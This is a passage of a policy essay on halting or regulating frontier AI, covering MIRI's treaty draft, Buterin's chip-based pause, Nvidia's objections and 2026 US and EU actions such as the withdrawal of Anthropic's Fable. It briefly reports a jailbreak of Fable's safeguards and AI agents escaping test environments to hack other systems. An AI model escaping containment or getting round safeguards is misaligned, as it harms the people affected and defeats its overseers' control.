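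The research rules don't have to work perfectly to be useful. If they slowed the improvement from threefold to 30 per cent a year, 16 chips would be enough after about 29 years instead of seven. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on new methods in secret, and MIRI's team admits that intelligence agencies might miss them. Even under the present limits, someone with 16 unregistered H100s could complete a run of 10^22 operations in about a week. A larger run legally requires two inspectors in the room, but the chip register would not reveal one on unregistered chips.

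The agreement would let officials tighten its rules as technology changes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately lower a threshold or widen the definition of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it unanimously. The unanimity rule would protect each government from the other, but it would give citizens much less protection against a measure that both governments like, and the Chinese government has a long record of monitoring its own people.

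### The freedom to leave

The technical body would be far weaker than the world government Caplan feared or the world state that troubles Thiel. MIRI's team also moved away from the more centralized body it had earlier proposed in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and now relies more on governments' existing intelligence agencies. In Caplan's terms, the number of countries would not fall, so officials of a repressive state could still see freer countries and envy them.

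AI researchers under the agreement, though, would have almost nowhere else to go. Member countries would refuse to sell chips to nonmembers, and as a last resort could attack any facility developing superintelligence. MIRI says a country could withdraw after giving a year's notice, but the others could use that year to make sure it did not keep the means to build it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes a similar point about world government, which it argues would be dangerous because the people it harmed could not "vote with their feet".

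The halt has to be this severe because it would protect nobody if one country could opt out. It therefore cannot let people escape it by moving abroad, the option libertarians usually want. The best protection available is to keep its scope narrow, so that people lose the freedom to do one kind of research but can still leave a country to escape any other kind of bad law.

### The nuclear comparison

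Yudkowsky denies that a halt to AI development would require a tyranny. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he writes that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons. Governments slowed the spread of the weapons without one. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, now monitors more than 700 of them with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Nearly all of this surveillance covers buildings and materials, and most people never encounter it.

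The International Atomic Energy Agency's record would not be good enough for AI if Yudkowsky is right about the danger. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. Other countries have so far deterred all four from using them. Nobody could deter a superintelligence that was already out of control, so MIRI's team says that even one must never exist. An AI inspectorate would have to do better than the nuclear one, and it might need more intrusive powers to do so.

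Physics also made nuclear weapons easier to control. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and after eighty years of research households still cannot get either. Nuclear controls could stay fairly mild because these materials were rare. Bostrom's imaginary bomb shows what might have happened if nuclear weapons could be made without them. Nobody has found a similar minimum requirement for AI. People learn from far less data than current AIs do, which MIRI's team takes as a sign that much more efficient methods exist. The nuclear precedent therefore holds while AI depends on rare equipment, but becomes much weaker after that.

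AI chips may now be even easier to track than uranium, which many countries mine. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. China is developing its own supply chain, so chips may become harder to track.

Nuclear secrecy law is also a precedent for restricting research. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody comes up with it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 officials tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. They dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated freedom of speech. So a country can restrict a branch of science for decades and remain free. But most of the people who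 knew how to build a bomb had worked for the government, whereas most AI researchers work for companies and universities and have published much of what they know.

Yudkowsky says the ban would add very little to what most people are forbidden to do. He describes the forbidden act as a plan to "spend billions of dollars to smuggle computer chips" and build a superintelligence in an illegal datacenter. He is right that few people would notice such a rule, but MIRI's draft starts to apply at about half a million dollars' worth of chips, and its research rules apply even to people who own none. His defense of predictable, lawful force fits the 16-chip limit well, because owners can count their chips. Researchers may find it much harder to predict whether an official will decide that a new training method has moved AI too far "toward superintelligent performance".

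### Tyranny without limits

Some supporters of a halt think that freedom would be in more danger without one. MIRI's team accepts that governments could abuse the power to register chips and track researchers. But it says that if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and it expects that they could keep that power permanently. The team also offers the reassurance that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance, but this will reassure few libertarians.

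Wei Dai supports a pause partly because he fears concentrated power, and Daniel Kokotajlo shares that fear. In AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, a small committee of officials and executives controls superintelligence even in the ending where people keep control of it. Kokotajlo wants rules partly to prevent this. Thiel also fears concentrated power but expects it to come from a different source.

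In 2008, Caplan considered Bostrom's suggestion that a country with a breakthrough in AI could use it to subjugate the rest of the world. He thought this highly implausible because modern communications would let other countries catch up first. Their disagreement resembles the one between Hanson and Yudkowsky. If rivals stay close in AI capability, no company or country can easily dominate the others, and unregulated AI is less of a threat to freedom.

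Yet Caplan's own account of tyranny gives a reason to think that more capable AI could make existing dictatorships last longer, even if no one governs the whole world. He thought that totalitarian governments were vulnerable because their officials could lose faith. A dictator with loyal AI could replace many of those officials, along with the soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Bostrom's freedom tags would also depend on AI, since no government could hire enough people to watch everyone.

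A halt on AI development would only partly prevent governments from using AI for repression. MIRI's agreement would let them keep the AI they already had, and current systems can search video, translate conversations and compile files on dissidents. A halt could prevent the development of AI able to run a police force or an army without human cooperation. But a government could also use the halt as an excuse to track its critics, so whether a halt is better than no halt depends on which abuse is more likely and how easily people could reverse it. Removing inspectors from a datacenter is probably easier than overthrowing a ruler who no longer needs anyone's obedience.

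### Buterin's pause and Nvidia's objections

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has looked for ways to reduce the danger without giving anyone so much control. In November 2023 he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defense easier than attack, especially those that do not need a central authority. For example, better air filters and vaccines would make an engineered virus less deadly, and more secure software would make hacking harder. If people could protect themselves this way, governments would have less reason to watch everyone for signs of an attack.

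MIRI's team supports such work but does not think it is enough. Some attacks may always take fewer resources than defending against them, and even where defense eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a while. An AI that can find software flaws might exploit them before anyone has patched the software in the world's power stations. A superintelligence could also invent weapons that nobody had thought to prepare for.

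Buterin accepted that stronger measures might be necessary. In January 2025 he proposed starting with legal liability for harm and, if that failed, a temporary pause on industrial-scale hardware. The pause would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical time. In one version, each large AI chip would contain a secure component that stopped it from working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, signed an approval every week. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

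The approval would cover every chip in the world or none, so the three bodies could not shut down a company they disliked while leaving its competitors running. They also would not need to know what anybody was computing. MIRI's version could include a remote switch that lets the Executive Council disable particular chips, which would be better for punishing a cheat but easier to abuse.

Under Buterin's design, all three bodies must sign for large AI systems to keep running, so any one of them could threaten to stop every such system on Earth, including those that hospitals rely on. A government that gained control of one body could use this threat for blackmail. The pause would also work only on chips built with the secure component, so manufacturers would have to start installing it years before anyone wanted a pause.

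Better methods could undo much of the pause too. If efficiency kept tripling each year, each remaining chip would be nine times as useful after two years. A 90 per cent cut would then leave developers with the equivalent of 90 per cent of their original computing power, while a 99 per cent cut would leave them with 9 per cent. Efficiency gains would probably slow, since researchers need chips to test their ideas, but the smaller cut might still delay AI development much less than its size suggests.

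Nvidia opposes putting such controls into its chips. In August 2025, after members of Congress proposed requiring advanced chips to verify their location, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device designed to let the government read private messages. The government abandoned it after researchers found security flaws. Reber distinguished a kill switch from software for finding or erasing a lost phone, because the phone's owner decides whether to use that software.

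Nvidia has a financial interest in this dispute, since controls could make its chips less attractive abroad. But Reber's warning about hackers is a serious objection to Buterin's weekly signatures and MIRI's remote switch, because someone who broke into either system could disable chips around the world. It is a weaker objection to location checks, because a hacker could use them to find a chip or fake its location, but not to turn it off. In December 2025 Nvidia itself announced optional software that lets customers check where their chips are. This is useful to an owner worried about theft, but a smuggler would not install it.

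MIRI's team agrees with Nvidia that current hardware is not secure enough to rely on. The team expects owners could bypass remote monitoring, and cites an estimate that controls able to resist a determined government would take two to five years to develop. Until then, it proposes sending inspectors to the datacenters or having the chips switched off.

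## How governments have handled AI so far, and whom the record supports

No government has adopted MIRI's agreement or Buterin's pause. But in 2026 the United States and the European Union both began using power over frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), so some old forecasts can now be compared with events.

Critics of the AI exception had made four main forecasts:

- The largest AI companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.
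- Officials would use their power secretly and arbitrarily. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a White House that vetted models before release could extract concessions from companies waiting for approval.
- Politicians would neglect the risk of extinction in favor of nearer concerns.
- Governments would restrict private AI while securing it for themselves.

Defenders had made three:

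- Regulation would slow AI down, even if it was clumsy.
- Legislators could write useful rules for the few largest developers.
- Without early rules, governments would panic later and act badly.

Many people who had given up on politics also believed that no government would dare to restrict the leading AI companies at all.

### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. On 2 June President Trump responded to such models with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order has the director of the National Security Agency use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government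 access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom officials help choose.

The scheme is officially voluntary, and the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* predicted that the order would lead to licensing anyway, and thought lab employees and the public had a right to know how it worked.

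On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 with strong safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. It gave Mythos 5, a version without the strictest safeguards, only to selected organizations. Two days later Amazon told the administration that it had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to an Axios report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once and Future Fable 2*.

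The next day, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models. A person close to the company said officials gave it 90 minutes and no details, while a White House official said they had spent hours begging. Dario Amodei asked for more time and information. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using the models. Anthropic had no way to check its customers' citizenship, so it shut both models down for everyone.

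The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the researchers' report and who by some accounts was speaking to the press for Anthropic, agreed that the order was out of proportion. A commenter was less reassured, because a weaker model may recognize a flaw in a few lines of code but be unable to find it in a whole program.

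David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argued on the administration's behalf that Anthropic had itself described Mythos as a cyberweapon and was therefore responsible for fixing any hole in the safeguards. Mowshowitz, who reproduced Sacks's argument in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, replied that Anthropic could probably fix one jailbreak over a weekend, but that nobody could promise there would never be another.

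How officials acted is easier to judge than the danger. They acted within a day of Amazon's call, without a published standard, and used export law to take a product off the American market. The Harvard Law Review examined how well that law fit the case and noted that the administration had rescinded a rule that would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

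The administration lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company notice that mjtsai (2026) quoted, and Fable returned the next day. By then officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed but said it did not want this to become the "long-term default", as RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026) reports. The administration approved a general release about twelve days later. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the request to OpenAI that Anthropic had not been a special case.

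### A framework nobody can read

Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amounted to licensing, although none did alone. OpenAI had agreed to the government's request only after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed some of what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

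Conner gave examples of what this secrecy would allow. Before an election, a president could let the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use a new model early. He could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the public might never find out if it did.

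On 29 September the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know the standards. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown there were still no new laws and "no real enforcement".

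### Whether June changed anyone's mind

Some opponents of regulation told Anthropic that it had got what it asked for. Mowshowitz compared this to telling someone who had complained of a cold house that they could not object when somebody burned it down. He called the new system more or less the worst possible form of licensing, but he also thought Anthropic should have withdrawn the models when asked and continued to argue afterwards. His one consolation was that nobody could now say the government would never act.

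Yudkowsky could not tell whether the order would turn out well. He disliked that it singled out one company, and he expected officials or courts to overrule it. But he thought it might discourage investors from funding ever-larger models, and that it disproved the belief that governments would never give AI companies orders, which had led some people to give up. Soares also concluded that government inaction was not inevitable, but added that it would be hard to get world leaders informed enough to act sensibly. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the danger of AI, welcomed the precedent even though he thought the order was spiteful and stupid. Mowshowitz disagreed with Shapira because he expected bad government decisions to do harm unless there was a specific reason to think otherwise.

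None of these people gave up the AI exception because of what happened in June. Mowshowitz wanted the government to become more competent and to educate its decision-makers. A reader told him this was the wrong conclusion, because politicians would never reason the way Anthropic did, and any government with the power to decide who gets advanced AI would keep behaving like this. The reader concluded that safety had to work without wise officials.

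This is a serious challenge, because someone who blames every bad intervention on poor execution can never learn that governments are bad at intervening. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, who had asked for a treaty that would stop everyone and had never predicted that an order against one company would help. The episode should still make his supporters less confident that governments would enforce a treaty fairly.

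Opponents of regulation moved a little more. Adam Thierer, a libertarian who usually wants governments to leave AI developers alone, joined Neil Chilson in asking Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety" with clear standards and civilian control. Dean Ball also wanted Congress to step in, arguing that officials were using the claim that they did not regulate AI as an excuse to refuse laws limiting their own power. Neither was a complete conversion, since Thierer and Chilson wrote that the episode showed "yet again" why Congress must act, and Ball had already supported California's disclosure law.

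A Biden-era rule required companies to report their safety practices. Ball complained that Marc Andreessen, another opponent of regulation, had called this rule an existential threat to American AI but had approved of the far harsher order against Anthropic. If Ball described him fairly, the charge of inconsistency applies to at least one prominent critic of regulation too.

### Europe's written rules

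The European Union offers a better test of rules that companies can read in advance. The Next Web reported in August that the European Commission had been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale since the 2nd of that month. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which would be 30 per cent of turnover for a company with €50 million. A smaller developer could therefore face a proportionally heavier fine, though the Commission could choose a lower one.

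By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a finished product but not the experiments in which its developer first loses control of it, the stage that most worries supporters of the AI exception.

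### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked the industry to slow down and acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Sacks answered that the companies were free to slow down on their own. According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he wanted product liability to discipline them, not a system of government approval. Like Robin Hanson's similar proposal, this relies on companies being able to pay for the harm they cause.

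On 30 November Amodei proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and officials could block its training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. The government would also moderate the whole industry's pace.

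Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He seems to have had the events of June in mind when he asked for a defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive" decisions (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

Sacks called the plan obvious regulatory capture. He argued that large companies with a single family of models could absorb its fixed costs, but the many businesses adapting small models for their own use could not. His objection is strongest if the rules cover those businesses. In October he had commented on a draft bill he said Anthropic wrote. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. Sacks thought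 some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

A rough calculation supports him on this point. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 2,900 of the leading chips of 2024 for 100 days. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the run costs about $14 million. If the price of computing power keeps falling by 30 per cent a year, the same run will cost about $2.3 million in five years, which many startups could afford. A threshold set in dollars, like the $100 million in SB 1047, would exempt those startups. But it would also exempt increasingly powerful models as training became cheaper, and VandeHei and Allen point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

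### How to tell sincerity from self-interest

One way to judge Amodei's motives is to ask which of his proposed rules would hurt Anthropic. The waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because a competitor without a much stronger model would have nothing to hold back. Testing and paperwork would burden smaller companies more. Amodei also wants tighter limits on China's access to chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Those measures would protect Anthropic from competitors whether or not they improved safety, so the package does not settle what his motives are.

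Amodei's record from before the rules could benefit him is better evidence. He was working on AI risk by 2016 and testified to the Senate about regulation in 2023. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates Anthropic's clear lead over its competitors only to Mythos. In June 2026, when the government used its power against Anthropic, the company objected to the procedure but repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases. If Anthropic had supported regulation only to burden other companies, it would have had a good excuse to change its position then.

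Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed training its next model by six weeks, and it now waits 14 days before using a new model for research on more capable ones. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic may sincerely want to be careful but fear that a longer wait would let less careful competitors overtake it, or it may only want good publicity with little delay.

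Sacks has an interest too, because he is a venture capitalist and investors in startups gain from light regulation. He also defended the June order, although it let officials withdraw a product without the legal safeguards he would presumably want for startups. In practice, motives matter less than the text of the rule. Even if Anthropic supports a bill partly out of self-interest, legislators can remove the parts that protect the company from competition and keep the parts that would constrain it.

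Suspicion of Amodei extends beyond the right. Writing in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution (*There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026). In the conservative National Review, Terry described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside his company (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

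### Competence before rules

Less than eight weeks before Fable disappeared, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) warned that an unprepared government might regulate AI incompetently and harm the industry without helping the public. The paper argued that governments should avoid strict rules for the time being, but build expert institutions, secure access to information about the most advanced systems, and create flexible legal powers to use if a serious danger appeared.

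Winter and Bullock's argument starts from the possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, perhaps as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can predict its effects well enough to write detailed rules now. Congress tried to anticipate technology with a 1992 law on home taping, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. But institutions take years to build, and states will not leave a technology with great military uses entirely to the market. Winter and Bullock suggest that even libertarians would struggle to defend a free market in nuclear weapons.

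Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on preparation. They think even a 5 per cent chance that a measure will help justifies its cost, given how much is at stake. This reasoning works for money, since the worst outcome is that taxpayers lose it. It works less well for legal powers, because officials could misuse powers that turn out to be unnecessary. Winter and Bullock do tell governments to be wary of interventions that backfire, but a public choice economist would doubt that officials could resist using such powers.

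The events of June support their warning about incompetence better than their remedy. The government already had some expertise and had spent weeks working with Anthropic to test Fable's safeguards. But the policy researcher Miles Brundage noted that no reporting indicated that experts at the government's AI testing center or the National Security Agency had taken part in the decision. If they did not, hiring more of them would have changed little, because nothing obliged the White House to listen to them.

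Conner's proposals address this gap. He would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure and court review, and Congress could override the decision. Combined with expert staff, these limits would answer much of the complaint about June. People who expect superintelligence very soon may find this approach too slow, though Winter and Bullock invite them to support it while campaigning for more. Winter and Bullock themselves think a treaty banning frontier development is a bad idea and has no realistic chance in the near future.

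### The forecasts scored

| Forecast | Evidence from 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies would capture the rules | Amazon and others prompted the June action, but officials restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI; Congress has not passed Amodei's proposals | Untested |
| Officials would act in secret | Classified tests and an unpublished framework | Supported |
| Officials would use power arbitrarily | A same-day order with no published standard | Supported |
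| Governments would neglect extinction | The American test covers only hacking; Europe has asked about containment | Mostly supported |
| Governments would secure AI for themselves | American agencies can get models before other partners do | Partly supported |
| Regulation would slow AI down | Fable was unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was limited for about 12 | Supported for releases, untested for development |
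| Legislators could write useful, targeted rules | California, New York and the EU require some disclosure, with unknown effects on safety | Untested |
| Without early rules, governments would panic | The June order | Supported |
| Governments would never restrict leading AI companies | The June order | Contradicted |

The critics predicted officials' behavior better than the defenders did. But their success is weaker evidence against legislation than it appears, because the worst abuse happened without a law on frontier models. The June order fits both the forecast that officials misuse power and Scott Alexander's forecast that governments without rules will overreact. Comparing the order with how the European Commission treats companies under a published statute would be a fair way to separate these explanations. If the Commission's decisions prove just as hasty and opaque, the critics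 will have a much stronger case than the defenders.

The delays were also shorter than the defenders' argument requires. Anthropic's voluntary six-week postponement was more than twice as long as Fable's absence. The export order stopped Anthropic's foreign researchers from using its best models, and Ball joked that this was the first regulation of self-improving AI. But the order did not stop anyone from training a new model, and a late release gives safety researchers little extra time if the company keeps developing stronger systems in private.

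Governments have paid some attention to the risk of extinction. The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Neither limits what a developer may build. After the agents' escapes, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient, and asked for mandatory incident reporting and powers to investigate incidents.

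Congress may soon provide a better test of the forecasts that remain untested. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton he expected the administration to veto anything they passed and doubted that enough Republicans would join them to override the veto.
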